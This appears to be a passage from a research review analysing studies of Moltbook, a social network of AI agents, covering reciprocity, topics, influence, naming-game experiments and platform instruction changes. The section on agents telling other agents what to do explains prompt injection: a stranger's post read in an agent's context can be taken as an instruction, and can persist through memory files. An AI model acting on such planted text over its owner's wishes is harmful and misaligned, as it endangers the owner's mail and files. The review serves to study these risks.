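Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 3.3 percent. Of the 1,151,825 links they counted, each from one agent to another it had responded to, 37,710 were reciprocated. These links connect 18,855 pairs of agents, or 1.7 percent of all pairs that interacted.

Other studies report quite different values. If a fraction r of links is returned, both sides have responded in a fraction r/(2 − r) of pairs. This conversion puts all four studies on the same scale.

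| Study | Period | What counts | Links returned | Pairs in which both responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Comments and replies | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To 4 February | Comments and replies, English posts | 12.9% | 6.9% |
| *Let There Be Claws* | 28 January–8 February | Comments on posts only, at most 100 per post | About 1% | About 0.5% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | Interactions, with some nested replies missing | 3.3% | 1.7% |

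Much of the disagreement comes from what data the researchers could collect. *Let There Be Claws* left out replies to comments, which are the easiest way for an author to answer a commenter, so it was bound to find little reciprocity. Accounts that flood the platform also lower measured reciprocity, because commenting on thousands of posts creates thousands of links that nobody is likely to return.

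Human platforms show more reciprocity on every version of the measure, though the comparison is loose. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22 percent for Twitter, but that is the share of follow relationships that are mutual, and following someone back takes less effort than answering them. They also cite 30 to 60 percent for online communities. Even the highest figure for agents, Holtz's 19.7 percent, is well below that range.

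### Do the comments respond to the posts?

The speed of the replies is poor evidence of scripts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the first comment on a post arrived after a median of 55 seconds, and they call the response times incompatible with reading and composing. Elsewhere they acknowledge that a language model could do both within seconds. With many agents on the site, one is also likely to arrive soon after a post appears. If 10,000 agents each visit every 30 minutes at random times, a visit starts every 0.18 seconds on average. The researchers' data on the 100 busiest accounts are better evidence of scripts, since 26 percent of the gaps between consecutive actions were shorter than a second.

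Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the text of comments and posts using a language model trained to recognise how statements in an argument relate to one another. The model detected no argumentative link between comment and post in 64.6 percent of cases. In 34.2 percent one text supported the other, in 1.3 percent one rephrased the other, and in 0.01 percent they conflicted.

They conclude that most comments have no connection in content to what came before, which goes beyond what the classifier measured. A greeting, a joke or a request for details may be a relevant reply without supporting or opposing anything. The near absence of conflict is also hard to reconcile with the findings of De Marzo and colleagues, who found a word from their list of disagreement terms in the comments on about 36 percent of posts. Such words don't always signal disagreement, but the classifier may have missed some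 disagreement.

The other evidence of irrelevance is that comments share few words with the posts they answer. Zerhoudi and colleagues give the overlap as 0.69 percent in one passage and 3.2 percent in another. The higher figure is compatible with a relevant comment. If a post uses 100 different words and a comment uses 15, five of which also appear in the post, they share 5 of the 110 different words in the two texts, an overlap of 4.5 percent.

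Agents may rarely argue with a post, but the researchers' own topic labels suggest that comments often stay on its subject. Of the comments classified as being about identity, 61 percent appeared under a post about identity. If comments were placed at random, that figure should be close to 22.5 percent, identity's share of the content. The corresponding figures for technology were 62 percent and 21 percent.

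Dube and colleagues classified 47.9 percent of comments as low in substance because they were social pleasantries, promotion or predictable continuations that contributed nothing new. Their total rises to 62.3 percent when they include comments that their software could not assign to a topic, but a comment that is hard to classify can still be substantive. In Holtz's data, 34.1 percent of all messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates made up 16.1 percent. Posts also did little to start conversations. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* counts about nine posts titled with a statement for every one titled with a question.

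### What they write about

The most common type of post in Moltbook's first 40 days was probably an automated command to create cryptocurrency. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 63.4 percent of all posts were in the default submolt, m/general, and that 64.1 percent of those were token-minting messages, or about 41 percent of all posts. Researchers who study what agents post about usually filter out many of these messages, so their percentages apply only to the remaining posts.

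Identity and consciousness are prominent in what remains, but estimates of how prominent range from about a fifth to two-thirds.

| Study | Texts | Method | Share about identity or the agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | Posts and comments without duplicates, first 3.5 days | At least one word from a list | 68.1% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Titles of English posts, to 4 February | Groups of similar titles, sorted by hand into six themes | 30.9% |
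| Dube and colleagues | English posts in the 100 largest submolts, to 18 February | Groups of similar posts, sorted by what they refer to | 21.3% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Filtered posts and comments, to 9 March | Similarity to posts that people had labelled | 22.5% |

Holtz's figure is far too high as an estimate of how often agents discuss identity. Its word list includes "being", "think", "feel" and "experience", so "I think the server is down" would count as a message about identity. The other three studies group whole titles or texts by meaning, and their results are much closer together. They do not show that interest declined after the first week, because each used different categories.

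Much of the rest is practical. Li, Ma and colleagues put 22 percent of posts under code and automation, 18 percent under cryptocurrency and markets, 16 percent under greetings and community rituals, and 8 percent under security. Only 5 percent were about helping people. Dube and colleagues read a sample of 300 posts and found that 103 were about the agent's own work. *What Software Engineering Looks Like to AI Agents?* (2026) compares the technical posts with GitHub Discussions, where human developers talk about their projects. The agents concentrated on security, memory, tools and coordination. They gave version numbers, error states and steps for reproducing a problem less often than the developers did, though another agent would need those details to check the advice.

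Studies disagree about whether submolts keep to their subjects. Li, Ma and colleagues found that 73 percent of posts in the philosophy submolt were about consciousness and identity, and 66 percent of posts in the crypto submolt were about economic activity. Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted posts into thirteen topics and concluded that 92.5 percent of submolts with enough posts to analyse were thoroughly mixed. Their most common topic in the philosophy submolt was AI and technology. A post asking whether a language model is conscious could easily fall into that category, so the two studies may be describing similar posts under different labels. The difference in the crypto submolt is harder to explain this way, because Zerhoudi and colleagues classified only 23 percent of its posts as being about cryptocurrency. Their study covered a month more than Li, Ma and colleagues' did, and the submolt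 may have changed.

### Why agents write about consciousness

Posts about an agent's inner life often describe its real circumstances in human terms. Li, Ma and colleagues quote one that includes the line "Every morning I wake up with no memories and check my own diary". This is close to how an OpenClaw agent's memory files work. A language model can describe them this way because it has learned from human writing, which has plenty of material about waking, forgetting and keeping a diary.

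*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) treats the frequency of self-referential words as a sign of "a high level of self-awareness". A model trained on human writing could produce the same words whether or not it experienced anything, so word counts cannot support that conclusion, and the posts do not prove that agents lack experience either. Li, Ma and colleagues therefore say that such talk is not evidence of consciousness.

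Researchers have proposed three sources for this behaviour: the model's training, the text that the agent's software and the platform give it, and prompting by people. Zerhoudi and colleagues lean towards training as the reason the agents' identities are so similar, because the similarity persisted through six changes to Moltbook's instructions. But those changes did not include the agents' private files. If thousands of owners kept OpenClaw's standard personality file throughout, that would also explain why their agents continued to sound alike.

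Dube and colleagues put more weight on the text in the agent's context. They inspected OpenClaw's code and traced how it assembles identity files, stored memories and material from the platform before the model writes anything. An agent that reads files about its name, character and memory on every turn has obvious material for posts about itself. Some of the agents' wording also comes from the platform. Ning Li traced the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instruction file, whereas Holtz had thought it emerged as a cultural norm among agents. Inspecting the code shows what text the model receives, but not how much each piece matters. Measuring the effect of the identity files would require running the same model with and without them.

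Dube and colleagues also report that self-referential topics made up 10.4 percent of all topics but 21.3 percent of posts, and describe this as selective investment in the subject. The difference could also come from their software, which forms topics by grouping posts with similar meanings. If agents write about themselves in much the same way, those posts will fall into a few large groups.

Training is still needed to explain the tone. Dube and colleagues attribute what they call existential distress to models describing their own condition in language learned from humans, but the distress itself is uncertain. In their study, fear made up 42.6 percent of the emotion in posts and comments that were not neutral. Li, Ma and colleagues used what appears to be the same kind of classifier on posts alone, and it classified 79 percent of the non-neutral posts as happy and 9 percent as fearful.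 Comments may be more fearful than posts, or the later weeks may have differed from the first. Either way, a classifier trained on human writing might mistake a plain description of lost memory or a security threat for an expression of fear.

Human prompting probably explains some of the famous posts better than it explains the number of posts in this category. Even the lower estimates put that number at about a fifth of several hundred thousand, too many for a few pranksters to have dictated. But pranksters could have started a theme that agents then found in the feed and continued.

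The sources can also combine in a single post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* reproduces a post titled "The doubt was installed, not discovered", in which an agent responds to the many others asking whether they are conscious. The agent calls their uncertainty "trained behavior" and credits its owner with helping it understand this. If that account is accurate, the subject came from the feed, the argument came at least partly from a person, and the model supplied the wording.

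## Do the agents influence one another?

Two Moltbook agents that write alike may have influenced each other, or they may have been alike from the start. Agents that run on the same underlying model share its learned tendencies, and agents that follow the same files, such as OpenClaw's SOUL.md template or Moltbook's checklist, work from the same suggestions. When an agent is influenced by posts it reads, it can copy them while they are in its context, or it can adapt and keep writing differently after they have left its context.

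Of the four possible causes of resemblance between agents, only copying and adaptation are forms of influence. To tell the causes apart, a researcher has to know when the resemblance appeared and what makes it go away.

| Source of the resemblance | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Shared training | Agents that have never read each other's posts already write alike, and a change of underlying model removes the resemblance |
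| Shared instructions | Agents change together when a file changes, whatever posts they have read |
| Copying | An agent resembles the posts it has just read, and stops when they leave its context |
| Lasting adaptation | An agent moves towards what it has read and stays there on later visits |

A submolt can also look uniform because each agent posts where its style already fits, even if no agent has changed. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that observational data generally cannot separate such sorting from influence. An experiment could separate the two by showing a post to a random half of a group of agents and withholding it from the rest. The main studies of Moltbook instead rely on comparisons over time.

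### A test for socialization

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting adaptation. They define socialization as a change in an agent's behaviour from sustained interaction, beyond any drift that would have happened anyway. Their data include 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments from the launch to 8 February, and leave out any post that appeared unchanged more than 1,000 times.

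Li, Li and Zhou converted each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. After the first few days, the average embedding of each day's posts hardly changed, while individual posts remained far apart. They describe this as a stable centre with a diverse periphery.

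The two results are closely related. If every embedding has length 1 and c is the average embedding of a day's posts, then

average similarity of posts from days i and j = |c_i| × |c_j| × similarity of c_i and c_j

Posts can differ widely even when their daily averages match. If pairs of posts had an average similarity of only 0.1, each daily average would be a vector of length about 0.32, but any two daily averages could still have a similarity of 1. (The example is this reference's own.) The result means that the mix of posts stayed much the same, which could happen with or without influence between agents.

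The tests of individual agents are more informative. Li, Li and Zhou split the history of every agent with at least ten posts into an early and a late half. Most agents changed little between the two. The rest changed in unrelated directions, and were as likely to move away from the platform's average as towards it.

They then tested whether commenting on a post changes what an agent writes afterward. Suppose an agent that usually writes about cooking comments on a post about encryption. If the post influenced the agent, its next 20 posts should be a little closer to encryption than its previous 20. As a baseline, the researchers made the same comparison using random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. The average change was about zero for both sets of posts, whether they compared meanings or sequences of words. They also found no response to votes, and call the overall pattern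 "interaction without influence".

This is good evidence against strong, lasting adaptation, but it comes only from very active accounts. An account needs 40 posts to fill both windows, whereas the average author in the data wrote about seven and a half. Accounts that post so much within twelve days are more likely than others to be scripts, which may not read anything. The windows are also too long to detect brief copying, such as when an agent borrows a phrase for its next post and then drops it.

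Li, Li and Zhou also looked for lasting leaders. They ranked agents each day by PageRank, which gives an agent a higher score when high-scoring agents comment on its posts. The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first days, and the agents in the top places changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five received comments that named an account or post, and only one received comments that named real ones. The agents evidently had no shared knowledge of who mattered. They could still have been affected by popular posts without knowing who wrote them.

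### Communities that sort instead of adapting

Twelve days may be too short for a community to form. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* analyses 377,018 posts in 42 submolts over the 100 days to 6 May. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 submolts and significantly less alike in eight. The distance between submolts' vocabularies trended upward in 816 of 861 pairs.

If agents were adapting to their communities, those that stayed longest should show it most. Li, Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks. These long-term members did not converge significantly in any of the submolts where posts had grown more alike, so the growing similarity came from changes in membership.

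Newcomers seemed to fit in from their first post. The similarity between an agent's first post and the other posts in its chosen submolt averaged 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a random other submolt. The researchers conclude that agents choose communities that already suit them. Part of the fit comes from the subject, since a first post in a cybersecurity submolt will probably be about cybersecurity. Copying could explain some of the rest, because an agent usually reads the feed before it posts and may imitate what it finds there. In all 42 cases, the first posts were closer to the submolt than the agents' own profile descriptions were, as one would expect if the agents had just been reading there.

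The study also reports that agents whose posts fit the submolt stay longer, but the difference is about two days (3.69 weeks against 3.40). The measure of fit is also biased towards agents that post often. It compares each post with the average of all the others, including those by the same agent, so frequent posters pull the average towards their own posts.

### Norms and the mbc-20 flood

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about norms. They merged ten public collections into a dataset of 148,335 agents, 1.04 million posts and 3.16 million comments from 27 January to 28 February. For 189 submolts with at least 100 posts each, they grouped the posts by meaning and had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear norm. The model judged that 406 of the 861 groups did, and 130 of the submolts had at least one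 such group.

A norm in this sense is a recurring kind of post. One owner with a script can produce such posts, and so can a model or checklist that many agents share. In the usual sense, a norm also involves an expectation that others will conform and some penalty for those who do not.

The researchers checked the judge against posts from mbc-20, a token scheme on Moltbook modelled on the Bitcoin standard BRC-20. Every mbc-20 post contains a short block of structured data, so software can identify it with certainty. The judge's descriptions matched the software's count almost perfectly, but this is an easy case and does not show how well the judge recognises looser conventions, such as a tone or a way of greeting.

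Feng and colleagues count a flood of 356,389 token posts on 9 February alone, 96.0 percent of all posts that day. mbc-20 accounted for 57.2 percent of all posts in their dataset. The collection used by Zerhoudi and colleagues shows a surge to 148,897 posts a day on 11 and 12 February, so the size and date of the peak depend on the dataset. Li, Li and Zhou's data end the day before the flood.

The flood of token posts could have happened without agents copying what they saw in their feeds. Owners could have told their agents to claim tokens, installed the same skill or run scripts, and the tokens gave owners a reason to do so. If copying caused the flood, agents that had token posts in their feeds should have started making their own sooner than similar agents that had none.

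### Is a complaint enforcement?

Some agents objected. Of 160 submolts that had nothing to do with tokens, 47 received mbc-20 posts. In this group of submolts, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the scheme in ordinary language and classified 305 of them as complaints. Of these, 217 were direct objections and 88 were milder complaints, such as "my feed is 90% JSON blobs" (JSON is the format of the structured data). Complaints also appeared in 30 submolts that had not received mbc-20 posts.

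Feng and colleagues call this norm enforcement. But enforcement has to affect the offender, and they did not test whether any account posted fewer token messages after a complaint. There was about one complaint for every 1,960 mbc-20 posts. The complaints were also separate posts rather than replies to the offenders, so nothing would have prompted a script that published token messages to read them.

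Agents can sanction one another with downvotes, but they rarely do. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. Moltbook itself deleted the token posts that disappeared in February. Complaints may have helped if the operator noticed them, but the operator still did the enforcing.

The complaints may come from the models' training rather than from a norm the agents developed together. Language models learn from human forums, where people often complain about spam, so an agent could write such a post on its first visit. A simple check would be to show the same models a feed full of token messages outside Moltbook and count how often they object.

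Another result from Feng and colleagues looks more like adaptation. During agents' first seven days, the average similarity between their profile descriptions and what they wrote fell from 0.509 to 0.476. The researchers suggest outside influence as a possible cause. But many agents begin by introducing themselves, which repeats much of the profile, so the similarity would fall as soon as they wrote about anything else.

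### Conflict within threads

Feng and colleagues also found that hostility tends to cluster. They used a language model to identify open antagonism towards another agent. When the opening post was hostile, 13.7 percent of the comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent under other posts. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9 percent of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1 percent otherwise. Most hostile comments received no reply, so quarrels seldom grew into long exchanges.

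Copying is a plausible explanation, because an agent that replies to a hostile post has the hostile text in its context. But a divisive subject could also provoke both the post and the comments, and one quarrelsome account may have written several of the comments in a thread. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) warns that links between replies show association, not causation. It recommends comparing each agent with itself across threads, to remove fixed differences in temperament, and running simulations that vary the prompts, models and memory.

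Even if hostility spreads within a thread, the agents themselves may not have changed. An agent that is hostile under one post and polite under the next is responding to what it reads in each thread. This would fit Li, Li and Zhou's results, which rule out large lasting changes but show little about how an agent behaves within a single conversation.

### Telling other agents what to do

Agents may also influence each other's actions, not only their writing. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 early posts for language that urges action, such as "run", "execute", "must" or "how to". They found matches in 7,173 posts, or 18.4 percent. A single match is enough for a post to count, so "I use two memory files" could be included even though it doesn't tell anyone to do anything.

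Manik and Wang also sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Warnings, identified by phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" and "don't do this", were more common under posts that urged action than under other posts. Endorsements were slightly less common, and insults were rare under both. They see this as social regulation without a central moderator.

The keyword results could have a simpler explanation. Posts that mention running commands are often about security, so a commenter who writes "yes, that setup is risky" may be agreeing with the post's own warning. The sample also has only about one comment for every seven posts, whereas Li, Li and Zhou's data have more than six comments per post. Even genuine warnings could come from training alone, since developers teach their models to caution people about dangerous commands. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they do not know whether any agent carried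 out an instruction, so they cannot tell whether a warning stopped an agent from doing so.

One agent's post can act as an instruction to another because strangers' posts and the owner's requests appear in the same model context. Software can label each part, and developers train models to give less authority to text from strangers, but the model still has to determine which sentences to act on, and it can get this wrong. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, with the aim of having the agent follow it as an instruction.

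Moltbook's checklist also depends on agents acting on what they read. The owner has agreed to the checklist but not to instructions from strangers, and an agent may be unable to distinguish the two by their wording alone.

The amount of harm depends on what the agent can do. An agent that can only post might write something foolish, while one with access to its owner's mailbox and files could do serious damage. If an OpenClaw agent saves a stranger's post in its memory files, the post could keep influencing the agent even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

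Studies of posts would probably miss this kind of influence. An agent that followed a stranger's instruction to change a setting might go on posting as before, and Li, Li and Zhou's measures would show no change.

### The naming game

Laboratory experiments can show influence more directly, because researchers control everything the agents see. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025, used a naming game. Its players try to pick the same name as a partner. One interaction goes as follows:

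1. A program picks two of the 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, ten letters to choose from in random order, and a record of its last five interactions with the choices and points of each.
3. Each agent picks a letter without knowing the other's choice.
4. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.

Each agent is prompted to maximise its own points. The prompt does not mention a wider population, and no agent is rewarded for agreement across the group. All agents in a population run on the same model, either one of three Llama models or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

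At first the agents rarely matched, but with every model the whole population eventually settled on a single letter. In a simpler version with two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 repeated their letter 99.4 percent of the time after a match and switched to their partner's letter 97.3 percent of the time after a mismatch. A letter that becomes more common by chance therefore produces more matches and gains more users. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, at a similar speed once the researchers adjusted for group size.

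When the agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, populations always settled on A, because their shared training had already led individual agents to prefer it. With only Q and M to choose from, agents without any memory chose each about equally often, yet populations still favoured one of them. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

They traced the bias to how agents choose after failing with both M and Q. An agent on Llama 3.1 that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 84.8 percent of the time. An agent that had failed in the opposite order went back to Q only 45.1 percent of the time. By the third interaction, the overall chance of choosing M had risen from 50.8 to 56.3 percent, and it rose further in later interactions. Tests of single agents without a history would not have revealed this preference.

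The researchers also tried to overturn settled conventions by adding agents that always used the other letter. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the other agents switched. The share needed ranged from 2 percent to 67 percent, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The 2 percent figure comes from groups of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. Agents in those groups also remembered three interactions instead of five, which may have made them easier to sway. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 percent.

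### Negotiation or a shared preference?

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may be reproducing a known result from descriptions of such games in their training data. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents simply keep a name that has worked. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the models they questioned gave answers that assumed a single opponent. They also argued that if each agent kept its first successful name, different pairs would settle on different names and the group would never agree. Nor, they added, would a memorised script explain why a committed minority can reverse the outcome.

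The reply is a good answer to the idea of a memorised script, but agents that share a model may also share preferences, which make agreement easier. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for this with twelve open-weight models, again using 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Conventions formed with ten of the twelve models.

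In the main runs, every agent saw the names in the same order. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own order. Seven of the eight models tested this way still reached agreement every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, failed in one of three runs and was at least 14 times slower in the others. Even with shuffled lists, the agents agreed at least twice as fast as in the standard mathematical model of the game. Bin Tareaf concludes that shared preferences for certain names explain much of the agreement, and that the agents negotiate when those preferences are disrupted. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so a common order cannot explain their results, though shared preferences may have helped their agents agree.

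Committed minorities again had an effect in seven models, overturning the convention when they made up between 20 and 40 percent of the population. In two others they never did so, even at 40 percent. Small changes to the prompt sometimes mattered more. With Phi-3, writing the agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence reduced the share of runs that produced a convention from 90 percent to zero. All twelve models run on a single consumer graphics card and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which may behave differently.

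Moltbook's agents run on many different models, unlike the populations in these experiments. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed models from seven families in naming games and found that the stronger model's convention takes over. It attributes this to language models repeating whatever most of their memory contains, which larger models do more firmly. If the result holds outside the game, agents on the strongest models could shape a group's habits without intending to.

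### Why conventions seem weaker on Moltbook

In the naming game, the program puts the last five interactions into every prompt. An agent on Moltbook may return with no notes from its last visit, and without them it cannot learn which choice worked.

The program also pairs the agents repeatedly, always with the same question. The groups of 200 show that agents do not need to meet the same partner twice, but each must keep playing within a closed group. On Moltbook, by contrast, many accounts are active for only a few minutes, and those that stay can write about anything and ignore whatever they read.

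Finally, both agents in the game lose points when their choices don't match. An agent on Moltbook usually loses nothing by using a different word or format from everyone else, and it has no instructions to agree with them.

These differences are a plausible explanation, but the comparison cannot show how much each one matters. To find out, researchers would have to run the same agents on a forum like Moltbook and add, one at a time, a record of past encounters, regular partners and a reward for agreement. They would also need a finer measure of influence. The game records a single letter, whereas Li, Li and Zhou compare averages over 20 posts, which would barely change if agents came to share one new word.

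## What steers an agent: its instructions, its model or its setting?

An agent's next post depends on other agents' posts, its underlying model, its owner's private files and Moltbook's public instructions. Moltbook's software can also refuse to publish the post. Two groups of researchers have tried to separate these causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues, at the University of Passau, measured how the whole site changed when Moltbook rewrote its instructions. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a Columbia University team describes running thirteen of its own agents with different configurations.

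A platform operator can restrict agents by writing a rule in a file and relying on the model to follow it, or by having its server reject whatever breaks the rule. A server limit works even on a script that has never read the file.

### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Zerhoudi and colleagues found 41 dated copies of Moltbook's instruction files in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. The copies run from 30 January to 5 March: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md. They compared each copy with the next and identified six changes. For each change, they compared the site's activity in the seven days before with the seven days after. The last change has only four days after it, because their data end on 9 March.

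| Date | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds; posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Caps for an agent's first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new submolt | First-day actions per new agent fell 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 |
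| 14 February | Rule against cryptocurrency promotion in m/general | Crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Verification puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts rose 160%, from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | Redesigned heartbeat checklist | Posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

They conclude that hard limits and explicit checklist steps change what agents do, while general advice does not. For example, skill.md had long recommended upvoting good posts, welcoming newcomers and correcting mistakes, but agents rarely voted. If they are right, a platform operator who wants agents to do something should make it a numbered step.

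This is hard to establish because each change came within a week of another, so the seven-day windows overlap. The site was also offline in early February, and token posts flooded it around the 10th. The measured effects therefore need checking one at a time.

### The rule against crypto posts

The 83 percent fall in crypto posts looks like strong evidence for the rule of 14 February. But crypto's share of posts in m/general fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. Dividing the number of crypto posts by their share gives the total number of posts in m/general per day:

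before: 24,055 / 0.405 ≈ 59,400

after: 4,167 / 0.357 ≈ 11,700

Total volume fell by about 80 percent. Posts unrelated to crypto fell from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or 79 percent, although the rule did not apply to them. If crypto posts had fallen at the same rate, about 5,100 a day would have remained, roughly 940 more than actually did. Even if the rule caused all of that difference, it explains less than 5 percent of the fall of 19,900 crypto posts a day.

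Most of the drop probably reflects the end of the flood of token posts. In the data that Feng and colleagues compiled, 59.7 percent of all posts from the mbc-20 token scheme appeared on 9 February. That day fell in the "before" week, so activity in almost any other week would look low by comparison.

Crypto's share did fall to 15.1 percent in the week before 25 February, which could be a delayed effect of the rule. But the rule did not keep crypto out of m/general. Crypto's share rose to 53.1 percent the following week, though none of the six changes withdrew the rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that crypto agents got past the new puzzle or took advantage of the looser rules on following.

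It is also unclear why this counts as a hard limit. The quoted change is a sentence in skill.md: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." If Moltbook's server did not enforce it, the sentence was an instruction that agents could ignore, so its small effect is weak evidence about hard limits.

### The caps on new agents

First-day actions per new agent fell by 88 percent after the caps of 8 February. Nearly all of the fall was in comments, which dropped from about 29 to 0.4 even though the cap allowed 20. Posts hardly changed, going from 3.78 to 3.57.

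A cap of 20 could produce such a low average if a few accounts had written most of the comments. If 1 percent of new agents wrote 2,900 comments each and the rest wrote none, the average would be 29, and strictly enforcing the cap would reduce it to 0.2. The caps may therefore have worked by stopping a few accounts from flooding the site, with little effect on ordinary newcomers.

But comments collapsed across the site that week, including among agents too old for the caps to apply. Daily comments peaked at 2.2 million between 4 and 6 February and were below 10,000 on 11 and 12 February. The new agents were also probably different from those that joined before the change. Their number rose from 24,478 in the week before to 68,629 in the week after. That second week included the token flood, and an account that joins to create tokens has little reason to comment. Comparing new and older agents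 over the same days would help separate the effect of the caps from the general decline.

The average of 3.57 posts is above the cap of three. Moltbook may not have enforced the cap strictly, or some agents may have begun posting more than 24 hours after they registered.

### The puzzle and the new checklist

A puzzle meant to keep unwanted posts out increased posting by 160 percent, but about nine-tenths of the increase was pending posts, which had not passed it. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the share of posts with verified status fell from 60.3 to 27.6 percent, while the pending share rose from 28.7 to 66.8 percent. Verified posts rose from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day, or 19 percent, and pending posts rose sixfold, from 3,500 to 21,100.

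Pending posts are not visible to the public, so visitors would have seen a much smaller surge than the total suggests. Some agents may have resubmitted a post when the first attempt did not appear, which would inflate the total. Moltbook may also have been using the puzzle before it described it in skill.md, since about 11 percent of posts in the week before that change had already failed verification.

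The new checklist of about 1 March came during this surge, so the 48 percent fall started from an unusually high level. The 17,616 posts a day after the fall were still 45 percent more than before 25 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall directly to a new line in the checklist, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while," but the surge could also have been subsiding by itself.

Even if that line did cause the fall, this would be evidence against their conclusion, because the line is advice that leaves the decision to the agent. It gives no number, and no server can enforce it.

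The same checklist explicitly made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the first priority, but authors took part in 13.1 percent of their threads before the change and 12.7 percent after it. The share of comments with any upvotes rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent after upvoting became a step, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly.

Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the reply step needed more than four days to take effect. That is possible, but an agent that visits every half hour would have fetched the new checklist almost 200 times in four days. A more likely explanation is that much of the site's content came from scripts that never read the checklist, so a change in the agents that do read it could be hidden in an average over all threads.

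### Advice that agents may have followed

Some general advice also seems to have worked. Moltbook's instructions advised agents to follow others rarely and selectively, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the near absence of following to this. An agent can comply with this advice, or with the advice against unnecessary posts, by doing nothing, while welcoming newcomers requires it to notice one and take an extra action. Agents may find advice to hold back easier to follow than advice to do more, but two uncertain cases are not enough to establish this.

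Examples may also influence where agents post. Every sample post in the 41 archived files goes to m/general, so an agent that copies the sample request and changes only the title and text will post there without choosing to. Even with its token messages excluded, m/general held about 38 percent of the remaining posts. But no archived version used another submolt, so we can't compare where agents posted before and after a change in the example.

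Zerhoudi and colleagues also attribute the agents' agreeable tone and uniform vocabulary to the underlying model because both stayed the same, but none of the six changes targeted either. They explain absent authors inconsistently, blaming the missing checklist step in one passage and the model in another because the behaviour did not change.

Moltbook could settle much of this with an experiment. When agents fetch the checklist, Moltbook's server could send the old version to a random half and the new version to the rest. Both groups would see the same feed during the same outages and floods, so a difference in their behaviour would be good evidence that the text caused it.

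### Thirteen agents on the same checklist

The Columbia researchers did control what their agents read from their files. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, they compare a control agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with OpenClaw's default personality and operating rules, with three groups of four:

- Four agents had different personality files.
- Four had different underlying models.
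- Four had different operating rules in AGENTS.md. Two of these could act freely and two had to be cautious. One of each pair kept its memory files and the other did not.

All thirteen agents followed the same seven-step checklist, which included replying to comments, reading the feed, commenting and upvoting. Each made about 400 visits over one week. The researchers measured the average length of each agent's posts and comments, how often it asked questions, how often it used phrases of disagreement, and how many submolts it wrote in.

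| Agent | What was different | Mean words | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Personality: speaks rarely and briefly | 9 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Mirror | Personality: reflects others' tone | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Contrarian | Personality: challenges consensus | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
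| Explainer | Personality: explains everything fully | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Maverick | Rules: free, with memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Drifter | Rules: free, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, with memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
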